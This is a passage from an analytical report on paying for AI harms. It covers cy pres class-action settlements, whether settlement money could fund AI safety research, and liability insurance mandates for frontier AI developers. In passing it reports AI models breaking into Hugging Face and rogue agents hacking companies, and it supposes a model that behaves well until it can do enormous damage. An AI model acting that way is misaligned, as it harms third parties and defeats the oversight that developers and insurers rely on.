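Earmarks would also be harder to write for some AI harms. Opioid money can pay for addiction treatment, and Meta's can pay for counsellors. If a state won $500 million because a chatbot had weakened its residents' critical thinking, it could fund schools or research, but nobody could identify the residents who had lost most or show that the money had reached them.

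## Giving settlement money to a stand-in for the victims

Even when a class action succeeds, the lawyers may not be able to get the money to the people they represent. Many ignore the notice, others have moved, and sometimes a person's share would cost more to send than it is worth. A court can then use cy pres (from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible") and give the money to a charity or research group whose work should help the same people.

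The idea comes from the law of charitable trusts. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money for campaigning against slavery. Slavery was illegal by the time Massachusetts's highest court ruled on his will in 1867, so the court let the money go to helping former slaves. Class actions borrowed the idea in the 1970s. Bade (2021), in *In re Google Inc. Street View Electronic Communications Litigation*, describes a 1974 shareholder suit in New York whose settlement was too small to divide among a vast number of shares. The court approved sending the money to an employees' retirement plan. The analogy with trusts is loose, because the shareholders, unlike Jackson, didn't choose to give their money away.

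Leftover cy pres gives outside organisations the money that remains after class members have had a chance to collect. For example, *Woods v. Google LLC* (Northern District of California, 2025) describes a $100 million settlement between Google and its advertisers. Advertisers who collect a first payment may receive a second, and consumer groups get only what isn't worth redistributing. Under full cy pres, outside organisations get everything left after legal fees and other costs, and ordinary class members get no money.

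Courts can also divide leftover settlement money among the claimants who have already been paid, give it to the US Treasury or, in exceptional cases, return it to the defendant. Returning it weakens deterrence. Giving it to the Treasury preserves deterrence but doesn't specifically help the victims.

### How few people claim

The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) used data from seven settlement administration companies on 149 consumer settlements. In settlements that required people to file a claim, the median claims rate was 9%, but the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%. The claims rate was about 10% for mailed packets with a claim form, 6% for postcards and 3% for email.

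Larger payments did not measurably raise the claims rate. People may fail to claim partly because they don't recognise the notices. In a separate online experiment, fewer than half of the participants who read an emailed notice understood that it concerned a settlement or refund. The settlements studied came mostly from the administrators' largest cases, and nearly all involved direct notice to at least some people, so the figures may not hold for class actions in general.

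When the FTC has a customer list and mails refunds from its own cases without requiring an application, 67% of recipients cash the cheques, whereas usually only 5% to 20% of people apply when they have to. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* concludes that settlements should pay people automatically wherever possible. An AI company could pay subscribers automatically by crediting their accounts, but it has no billing records for bystanders whose data or work it used.

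### What a judge checks

Most of the large technology settlements discussed here came from California, so the most important rules are those of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. A judge there has to answer roughly four questions.

1. Can the settlement pay class members directly? Cy pres is available if proving individual claims would be burdensome or paying them would be costly.
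2. If some members have been paid and money remains, is another round worthwhile? In a 2018 case the Ninth Circuit allowed cy pres because people who had not claimed would have received less than $3 each.
3. Does the recipient's work match the claims? It must address the aims of the lawsuit, target the class and be reasonably certain to benefit its members.
4. Does the recipient have ties to the company or the lawyers? The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, would rule out a recipient whose earlier links with a party raise substantial doubts about whether it won the money on merit. The Ninth Circuit has never adopted that rule.

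Courts can reject a settlement if the chosen charities have too little to do with the claims. AOL, an internet provider, had inserted advertisements into its subscribers' emails, and the two sides agreed to give money to charities including the Boys and Girls Club. They said they could find no charity that suited the case. The Ninth Circuit rejected the settlement in 2011, noting that many nonprofits protect internet users from fraud and similar abuses. Other courts have been less strict. One gave money from a price-fixing case about NASCAR souvenirs to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children.

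### Four settlements with nothing for ordinary class members

| Settlement | Alleged conduct | Class members | Money for outside organisations | Amount per class member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lane v. Facebook*, approved 2010 | Told users' friends what they did on other websites | 3.6 million | $6.5 million | $1.81 |
| *Frank v. Gaos*, original version | Passed Google users' search terms to websites | 129 million | More than $5 million | About 4 cents |
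| Google Street View, approved 2020 | Collected emails and passwords from unencrypted Wi-Fi | 60 million | About $9 million | 15 cents |
| Google Location History, approved 2024 | Stored locations after users switched the feature off | 247.7 million | $42.64 million | 17 cents |

*Lane* concerned Beacon, a Facebook programme that could tell a user's friends which film he had just rented. The user had about ten seconds to block the notice by clicking on a pop-up. Facebook paid $9.5 million, of which about $3 million went to the lawyers and named plaintiffs. The rest was used to set up a new foundation for online privacy, with a Facebook representative as one of its three directors. The Supreme Court declined to hear an objector's appeal, but Chief Justice Roberts (2013), in *Marek v. Lane*, noted that nothing stopped Facebook from reviving Beacon under another name. He also listed questions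 that the Court had never answered, starting with when, if ever, judges should allow cy pres.

The Supreme Court took up full cy pres in *Frank v. Gaos*. The lawyers would have received $2.125 million under that settlement, according to *129 Million Class Members $0, Charities $6.5 Million, Attorneys $2 Million* (Mullenix, 2018). *Supreme Court Returns Class Settlement To Lower Courts* (2019) puts the charities' share at more than $5 million and also mentions new disclosures on Google's web pages. The justices sent the case back in 2019 because nobody had properly examined whether the plaintiffs had standing. Only Justice Clarence Thomas addressed whether such settlements are proper. He wrote that payments to third parties are not relief for absent class members, according to *Justices sidestep decision on propriety of "cy pres" class-action settlements* (Mann, 2019).

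The case then settled again, for $23 million, with a class of almost 200 million people. This time the money went to class members, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Opening Brief* (2024). The institute represents people who object to cy pres, so it has a reason to stress this result. Still, the result counts against the view that direct payment was impossible. Split among the whole class, $23 million would have come to about 12 cents each, so direct payments made sense only because most people would not claim.

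Street View was a better case for full cy pres. Google's camera cars had picked up private data from home networks as they drove past, but residents had no way of knowing whether their own data was included. To check a claim, an administrator would have had to establish that the claimant had an unencrypted network, that a car came within range, and that she was sending something private in that fraction of a second. A court-appointed expert spent three years checking this for 18 named plaintiffs, and the results were not entirely conclusive. One objector suggested a lottery among people who believed they belonged to the class, but most entrants would have been guessing whether they did.

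### Seventeen cents or five dollars

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the payment of $42.64 million from the Google Location History settlement to 21 organisations, including privacy projects at MIT and Yale (Clifton and Forrest, 2026, *In re Google Location History Litigation*). Judge Richard Clifton wrote for the majority. Judge Danielle Forrest thought class members should have had the chance to claim the money.

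The trial judge had estimates of what processing claims would cost. If those costs came out of the $42.64 million, the payments would look like this:

| Share of the class that claims | Number of claimants | Processing cost | Payment to each claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | $1.9 million | $16.45 |
| 3% | 7.4 million | $4 million | $5.20 |
| 7% | 17.3 million | $8.2 million | $1.99 |

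The FTC's average for email campaigns was 3%, so $5 is a reasonable guess. Clifton objected that a claims process would leave out nearly the whole class, while privacy work could help all of it. Forrest replied that even at the highest estimated cost, more than $30 million would reach people whom Google had allegedly wronged. She wrote that if a court gave all of an individual plaintiff's damages to charity, nobody would say the plaintiff had been compensated.

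Forrest and Clifton also disagreed about proof of class membership. Google said it could not reliably match accounts to people, because some people have several accounts and some accounts have several users. Forrest thought users might know whether they had switched the setting off, and that sworn statements and checks for fraud might be enough. Clifton worried about paying people who had never been in the class.

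As compensation, paying $5 to some victims seems better than paying nothing to any, and Forrest's proposal to try direct payment first would still allow cy pres for any money left over. The privacy grants may have done more good overall. They needed to be worth only 17 cents to each class member to justify their cost, but the majority relied on the recipients' commitment to privacy rather than evidence of what such grants achieve. The objectors' lawyer, Theodore Frank, plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the Daily Journal's *Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal* (2026).

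### Why *Bartz* should leave almost nothing over

The 91.3% claims rate in *Bartz v. Anthropic* isn't directly comparable with the FTC's figures, because it counts books, and one publisher could claim thousands. Still, the case had advantages over the Google cases. The lawyers could trace most of the owners, and about $3,000 a book is far more than most consumer settlements pay.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) treats cy pres as a last resort, with the stated intent "to eliminate any cy pres award". None of the money can go back to Anthropic. Unclaimed money goes to class members in further payments, unless sending them would cost more than the amount left. If posting notices is the obstacle, the administrator can pay only those who accept electronic transfers. After that, the plaintiffs may propose a cy pres recipient, which needs the court's approval and Anthropic's consent,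 and Anthropic can't withhold that consent unreasonably.

If another round of payments would cost $1 million, only a balance below that amount, less than 0.1% of the $1.5 billion fund, could go to cy pres. An authors' organisation might use part of it to help writers who never registered their books, but even the whole balance would come to less than 50 cents for each of the two million works that one objector said the settlement excluded.

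### The objections to cy pres

Paying charities should deter a company as much as paying its victims the same amount, but full cy pres may make a cheap settlement easier to reach. The class's lawyers usually earn a percentage of the fund whether it goes to victims or charities, and the company may prefer a donation that looks generous. Google's payment in *Gaos* rose from $8.5 million to $23 million when the money had to go to users. The class had also grown, but the payment per member still rose from about 7 cents to 12. (Years of further litigation may explain some of the increase.)

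Location History looks weak by the same measure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so the whole $62 million settlement equaled about an hour and a half of revenue. Forty states had obtained $391.5 million from Google over location tracking in 2022. Defenders of cy pres answer that the alternative may be no payment at all. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that the purpose of cy pres in class actions is to stop a defendant from walking away "scot-free" when nobody can distribute the money to the class. He also thought it gave the class no indirect benefit, which is consistent with that purpose if cy pres works as a fine.

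Conflicts of interest can reduce even that effect. A company loses little if it gives settlement money to a university it would have funded anyway. Facebook's seat on the *Lane* foundation's board was the most obvious conflict, but some of the *Gaos* money would have gone to universities that the class's lawyers had attended. The Ninth Circuit has tolerated such ties, reasoning that a recipient need not be ideal. Judges could require both sides to disclose past donations and personal connections, and cut the lawyers' fees when the recipient has little to do with the victims. The American Law Institute's rule would be stricter and seems worth adopting, since more than one charity is usually suitable.

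Some class members also object to the recipients' politics. MediaPost's *Judge Approves Google $62 Million Location Privacy Settlement* reports that objectors disagreed with some groups' positions on net neutrality and abortion. In the Street View case, an objector argued that the settlement violated the First Amendment by forcing him to subsidise speech he opposed. The Ninth Circuit answered that he could opt out. That deals with the legal objection, but it is not very realistic when only 0.01% of the people notified in the FTC's sample excluded themselves. Clifton replies more persuasively that no organisation could satisfy all of 247.7 million people.

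The hardest objection to answer is that class members give up their claims and get nothing in return. Judge Bridget Bade followed precedent in writing the Street View decision, but she added a separate opinion urging the court to reconsider cy pres. She noted that a person who opts out benefits from the privacy work just as much as a class member does, and keeps the right to sue. Public Citizen's *Frank v. Gaos* defends cy pres where direct payments are impracticable or the victims have already been fully compensated, provided that judges look closely at how the grants would help the class. As a partial solution, Bade suggested that when a company agrees to change its conduct, the class could accept the changes and keep its claims for damages. A company would probably pay less for such a settlement, because it could still face those claims.

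### Paying for AI safety research

Settlements with AI developers could fund research on AI safety, or organisations that monitor AI systems. Judges have already approved privacy settlements that fund university research, and the Ninth Circuit allows people outside the class to benefit too. But "AI safety" covers many kinds of work, and the recipient's work has to match the wrong that the plaintiffs sued over.

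| Claim that produced the money | Recipient that would fit | Would AI safety research fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's AI agents broke into a platform and exposed its users' data | A group that monitors AI agents for break-ins | Yes, if it studies how to control agents |
| A company sold subscriptions by exaggerating how safe its chatbot was | A group that tests chatbots and publishes the results | Yes for testing current products, but probably not for research on distant risks |
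| A company collected children's data without permission | A children's privacy group | No |
| Pricing software overcharged customers | A consumer group that audits such software | No |
| A developer pirated books | An organisation that helps authors protect their rights | No |

Even in the first two rows, a court should pay the victims first if it can. The subscribers are easy to find, so full cy pres would be hard to justify unless their losses were tiny. It would be plainly wrong in a case like Megan Garcia's, where a family has lost a child and knows whom to sue.

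Courts would find it hard to approve a grant for research into controlling much more powerful future systems, because the benefit to the class must be reasonably certain. They could much more easily approve a proposal to test the defendant's current agents every six months and publish the failures. That proposal would also be less open to the political objection than a grant to a group that lobbies for a pause in AI development, which many of the defendant's customers might oppose.

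The biggest practical problem may be keeping the recipient independent of developers. Organisations that test the most capable models often depend on developers for access, and researchers move between these organisations and the companies. A developer with a say in who receives the money, as Anthropic has in *Bartz*, could favour a friendly tester. The judge could require the recipient to disclose its funding and staff links, and bar the developer from vetoing publication. The grants might also be modest. The 21 Location History recipients received about $2 million each on average, enough for a small research team but far less than a leading developer spends on a single model.

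Cy pres also can't help when nobody can sue, because it only redirects money from an existing case. *Frank v. Gaos* confirmed that a court has no power to approve a class settlement if no named plaintiff has standing, as the National Law Review's *Questions Regarding Cy Pres Settlements Remain after Frank v. Gaos* explains. The race between AI developers therefore produces no settlement money for a judge to send to safety researchers. A settlement over a break-in by AI agents could pay for work that also makes a catastrophe less likely, but its size would depend on the damage from the break-in and the strength of the victims' claims, not on the risk to everyone else.

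## Requiring developers to carry insurance

Liability insurance pays the damages that its holder owes others. A developer has little reason to buy much of it if a disaster would bankrupt the company. A legislature could require developers to buy it, as almost every US state requires drivers to. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for such a law, modelled on the insurance requirement for nuclear power.

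Insurance would give victims somebody solvent to collect from. The developer would pay for risk right away, through its premiums, instead of after a disaster that may never come. The insurer, with its own money at stake, would want to know how the developer tests its models and who could steal them. It could charge a careless developer more, or refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixed a problem.

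Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to control risk outweigh this effect, which is most likely where companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not pay for this research.

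### Insurance pays only what the developer owes

Liability insurance compensates victims only when the insured party is legally liable. Under negligence law, a developer that took every precaution the courts expected is not liable for a disaster, so its insurer would pay nothing, however much cover the law required. Requiring insurance also wouldn't help with the race between developers or with weakened critical thinking, unless someone first became liable for them.

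The liability rule also affects how much insurers do to make their customers safer. Trout points out that courts usually judge care by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer can therefore save money by bringing its customers up to the usual standard, but it has little reason to fund research that would raise the standard. It can also spend money on lawyers instead of safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes lawyers supplied by cyber insurers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

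His contrasting example is workplace injuries. In the 1910s American states began making employers pay for these whoever was at fault. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and labour law also changed, so not all of the decline can be attributed to insurers.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, proposed a model bill that would remove the need to prove fault after a catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model did any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

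- killed at least 100 people
- seriously injured at least 500
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure
- did at least $1 billion of property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. A developer could not use the defense that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years if modified copies caused a foreseeable catastrophe. Businesses and universities that only use the model would be exempt, and a contract that made them cover the developer's liability would be void. Victims could sue individually or as a class, even if they had accepted an arbitration clause, and state attorneys general could seek civil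 penalties.

This is nearly the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, which would have freed careless developers from liability at about the same level of harm. It has the same kind of odd threshold. After 99 deaths and little other damage, the families would still have to prove negligence or a defect, but after 100 they would not. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 avoided that problem by setting no minimum level of harm, but it covered only people who weren't using the model, and only conduct that would have been wrongful if a person had done it.

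The institute's summary does not mention an insurance requirement. Without one, the bill would make judgments easier to win but no easier to collect.

### How much cover would change a company's mind

The judgment-proof firm described earlier, which has $10 billion in assets, would need $50 billion of insurance to make its $300 million precaution worth buying. The precaution cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, so it saves 0.5% of what the firm and its insurer would have to pay for a disaster. Together they could pay $60 billion, and 0.5% of that is $300 million.

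| Insurance on top of the firm's $10 billion | Total that victims could collect | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $50 million |
| $300 million | $10.3 billion | $51.5 million |
| $2 billion | $12 billion | $60 million |
| $50 billion | $60 billion | $300 million |

The last column assumes that the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects and takes the precaution into account. With $50 billion of cover, the precaution would cut the premium from $500 million to $250 million and reduce the firm's expected loss of its own money by $50 million. If the insurer based the premium on the firm's revenue instead, the $250 million saving would disappear and the firm would skip the precaution. Its victims could still collect up to $60 billion. A mandate can therefore compensate victims while doing very little to prevent the disaster.

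Nobody sells AI developers anything close to $50 billion of cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank report citing the Financial Times. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay for pirating books, and would cover 23 deaths at the $13 million per death that American regulators use. Specialist AI insurers offer most customers at most $25 million to $50 million.

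Trout talked to insurers and concluded that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of cover against catastrophes, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects no one to offer much more than $500 million. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, a $500 million policy would cost the insurer an expected $5 million a year, but the developer would pay $30 million to $50 million. The difference compensates the insurer for its uncertainty and for the capital it has to set aside.

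Insurers worry most about claims that arrive together. They can cover thousands of houses because few of them burn down in the same year. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. One flaw in a popular model could therefore hurt thousands of an insurer's customers at once.

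*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising some of the missing money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Buyers collect interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe happens. A trust holds the money in the meantime, which ensures it will be there but makes the bonds expensive. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. All the catastrophe bonds in the world, most of them for hurricanes and earthquakes, total roughly $60 billion, barely more than this one firm would need.

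### Insurers are excluding AI

Many businesses already have some cover for AI accidents without having asked for it. Their policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for a loss it never considered when it set the price. Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies.

Insurers are moving to exclude AI from their coverage. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG says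 it has no current plans to use its own.

In July 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company that writes standard policy wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Even without those exclusions, a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor might not cover what a rogue agent does. Henson finds in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that standard business policies also do not typically cover mental and emotional harm, which is much of what the families suing chatbot companies allege.

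The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm is exaggerated. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about ordinary business losses. Catastrophes are different, because insurers have sold cyber cover for more than two decades and still limit it for catastrophic losses.

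### Designing a mandate

Trout compares a mandate that he thinks would achieve little with one that he thinks could work.

| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use AI | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | All kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
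| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude weapons attacks and infrastructure failures | Insurers must cover them |
| Who may sell the policy | Any insurer, including one the developer owns | Financially strong insurers that the developer doesn't own |

Under the weak mandate, insurers would compete to cover small claims that they more or less understand and exclude everything else. They would have little to lose from a catastrophe, so they would wait to learn about the risk as claims came in. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on one customer would have to study the risk beforehand.

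Even $2 billion of cover would do little through the premium alone, raising the example firm's yearly saving from the precaution by only $10 million. The case for Trout's figure therefore has to rest mainly on inspection. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that tested dangerous models without proper containment, and under a mandate the developer could not operate without cover.

The ban on captives, which are insurers owned by the developer they cover, matters for the same reason. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive with enough money of its own could pay victims, but it is unlikely to overrule its parent company about releasing a model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead let a developer insure itself if investors gave it enough extra capital, with the required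 amount rising as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. This would still guarantee payment, but no independent insurer would inspect the developer.

Since no ordinary insurer would sell the policy that Trout wants developers to buy, he suggests that the industry form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would be paying for their accidents, and it could lend engineers who understand the models to the mutual. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A mutual seems to offer more expertise than this alternative but less independence, because a handful of companies that all want to release models quickly would be supervising one another.

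If no insurer were willing to cover frontier AI, an insurance mandate would be a ban on it. Weil argues that if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is true if the premium reflects the danger. But when insurers charge six to ten times the expected loss because they don't understand the product, a high premium is weak evidence that the product is too dangerous to sell.

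### Insurers or licensed auditors

Legislators have so far shown more interest in auditors than in insurance. Under the House's *FRONTIER Act*, the largest developers would have to hire licensed private auditors. A Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five such organisations for a trial starting in July 2027, and their certificates will count as evidence in court. A California bill that failed in 2026 would have shielded certified developers from liability. An Ohio bill would make courts presume that a certified developer is not liable for the kinds of harm its certificate covers. No insurance mandate for frontier developers appears to have passed in 2025 or 2026.

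Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. AI auditors have the same reason if they lose customers by being strict. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient auditors, but they would need technical knowledge to do so, and they rely on private auditors because they lack it.

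Weil would have insurers judge whether a model is safe, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the mistake. An insurer could hire the same experts an auditor would, or even the auditing firm itself. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and it could do both without judging the model's safety.

Supporters of auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products and whose tests manufacturers now pay for. Weil answers that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they were losing money on electrical fires. Today, the people who would get an electric shock from a manufacturer's product are its own customers, who look for the mark. A frontier model may instead harm those who never bought or used it, such as a company that a rogue agent hacks.

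CSIS defends licensed auditors in a report paid for by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes them. It replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas auditors would need a public licence and their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. This exaggerates the difference, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised the leading agencies since 1975 and gained formal powers over them before the crash. Weil's objection is also about the auditor's fee, which a ban on owning shares would leave in place.

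But insurers compete for customers too, and they can win business by asking fewer questions. If a disaster follows, they pay only up to the policy limit. Weil concedes that when the damage would far exceed that limit, an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also expects measures such as securing models against theft to reduce both small and large disasters. That seems plausible for the Hugging Face break-in, where weak containment was the problem, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do enormous damage.

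### Nuclear power, oil tankers and cars

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring catastrophes. Electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would sell only $60 million of it. Congress made the companies buy that much and promised to cover up to $500 million more. Congress has since shifted most of the cost to the industry.

| Source of money after an accident | Amount |
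|---|---|
| The plant's own insurance | $500 million |
| Contributions from the operators of every large reactor | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion altogether |
| Anything further | No fixed sum |

The Act caps liability at the industry's share and leaves Congress to decide what more to pay, though Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering losses beyond that share. An operator owes at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so the full amount could take more than six years to arrive.

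Claims from American reactor accidents have never reached these limits. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and operators have never had to make the shared contributions. Fukushima suggests that a worse accident could cost far more than the required insurance covers. Japanese law had required ¥120 billion of cover for the plant, and compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The government has advanced most of the money.

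The best evidence for nuclear insurance concerns its pricing. Premiums in the 1970s implied that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. Trout reports that later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure. Insurers also inspect plants and charge more for badly run ones. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, but federal regulators and an industry body inspect the same plants, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to insurance. After 70 years, insurers still offer less coverage than the roughly $700 million that the original $60 million would be worth today.

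Weil thinks the Act is a poor model for AI because of the cap. Regulators knew how to make reactors safe by other means, so the law could concentrate on compensation. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and he wants developers to bear as much of the risk of catastrophe as possible. He does favour the Act's shared contributions. CSIS adds that reactors are few and stand in known places, while a single faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once.

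Governments can enforce an insurance mandate strictly, as they do with oil tankers. Under a 1969 treaty adopted after a huge spill off Cornwall, a tanker's owner is liable for spills without proof of carelessness and must carry insurance. Victims can sue the insurer directly, and ports turn away uninsured tankers. In 2012 the United States and its allies sharply cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to the tankers that carried them. A government could similarly stop cloud companies from running a frontier model whose developer had no insurance.

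The required sums have not always been enough. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the insurance and an international fund that oil importers pay for provided about €172 million, but Spanish courts put the damage at around €1.6 billion. The treaty countries later created an extra fund. Large spills have fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two in the 2010s, although double hulls and port inspections probably did more than insurance to reduce them. Trout is especially critical of the American oil spill fund because it charges a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and reckless companies pay the same rate.

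Massachusetts began requiring drivers to carry insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Weil likes this example because the institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who are bystanders, as most victims of an AI catastrophe would be. But compulsory insurance may have made drivers less careful. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that more insurance led to more traffic deaths.

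Motor insurance also shows how a fixed minimum can become useless. From 1967 until 2025, California required only $15,000 of cover for an injury to one person. A minimum written into an AI law could be out of date within a year or two.

### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are pessimistic about insurance as a way to make AI safer because, they argue, cyber insurers did little in more than two decades to make their customers more secure.

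Cyber insurers had too little information about losses. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than thefts of personal data, and most did not disclose them. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not predict new ones well. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers were also bad at telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which miss technical details such as how a company has set up its encryption. Brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive and could take their business elsewhere. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. They also lacked good evidence about which safeguards work, partly because the lawyers overseeing investigations sometimes preferred not to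 record it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all this to be harder with AI, where even the victim may not know that a model helped to write the malware.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step. He also thinks AI is in one respect easier to assess than a new reactor, because testers can attack a model thousands of times before anyone gets hurt.

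Trout's other evidence is that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premium. This suggests they priced the total risk well, but it doesn't show that their customers became safer. Trout acknowledges that the profits also reflect careful exclusions and limits for catastrophes.

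He argues more convincingly that even a crude premium, one that ignores how careful a company is, can discourage activities that do more harm than good, because it rises with the size of the business. Without insurance, the firm in the example keeps selling a product that earns $400 million a year but does more harm than good. If it had to carry $50 billion of cover at a flat $500 million, it would lose money and stop selling the product. The insurance still wouldn't give it a reason to buy the $300 million precaution, because doing so wouldn't lower the premium.

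Schwarcz and Wolff would start with laws that make companies report incidents, so that insurers and regulators have data to work from. Trout agrees, and CSIS proposes a national database modelled on the one where pilots confidentially report their own near misses. The record of cyber insurance is a strong reason to doubt that thousands of ordinary policies will make AI safer. It is a weaker argument against a mandate for five or six developers, because an insurer with so few customers could afford to keep engineers at each of them, much as nuclear insurers employ their own engineers.

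### Losses above the limit

Any insurance mandate has to limit the coverage it requires, and someone has to bear the losses above that limit. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the losses when any one of them causes a catastrophe, much as every reactor operator would after an accident at any one reactor.

In the example, five other developers with $10 billion each would raise the total that victims could collect to $60 billion. The firm that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $10 billion, so the precaution would save it only $50 million a year. But the precaution would also save the other five developers a total of $250 million a year. The scheme would prevent the disaster only if those developers could pay the firm to take the precaution, or make it a condition of working together.

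The government could cover the next layer. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 11, Congress agreed to share their losses from future attacks, up to an industry-wide total of $100 billion a year. Trout and colleagues call this a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it made companies less careful. CSIS prefers layers like those for nuclear power, with about $500 million of private insurance, then tens of billions of dollars from the industry, and federal money only after that.

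CSIS also warns that the law must define an AI catastrophe in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether a war exclusion applied to Merck's $1.4 billion loss from the 2017 NotPetya attack. Terrorism cover depends on the Treasury certifying an attack, and the Treasury did not certify even the Boston Marathon bombing.

Trout proposes that the state insure developers directly and charge them a fee for each training run. Any company training a model above a certain size would have to take part. Trout wants the fee to be lower when the danger is lower. Nuclear operators once paid the government a similar fee, but it depended only on a reactor's power output, so they could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

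To estimate the danger, the government would survey experts every year or so, including some who work for the developers. Each expert would estimate the chance of a given disaster and predict what the others would answer. The scheme would pay most for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly then earns the most by being honest too. The government could leave out estimates from a developer's own experts when it calculated that developer's fee.

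Part of the revenue would support safety research, with larger grants for projects that several developers backed. If one developer gave a project $4 million, the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $1 million each, it would add $12 million, because their support would suggest that the research was useful to all of them.

A fee can deter a company even if nobody could pay for the disaster, because the company pays before it happens. For the firm in the example, the harm beyond its own $10 billion has an expected cost of $900 million a year. If the firm were charged that amount, taking the precaution would reduce the fee to $450 million, and the firm's own expected damages would fall by another $50 million. The total saving of $500 million would exceed the $300 million cost of the precaution, so the firm would take it. No insurer would need to hold $90 billion, but the government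 would have to cover that amount if the disaster happened.

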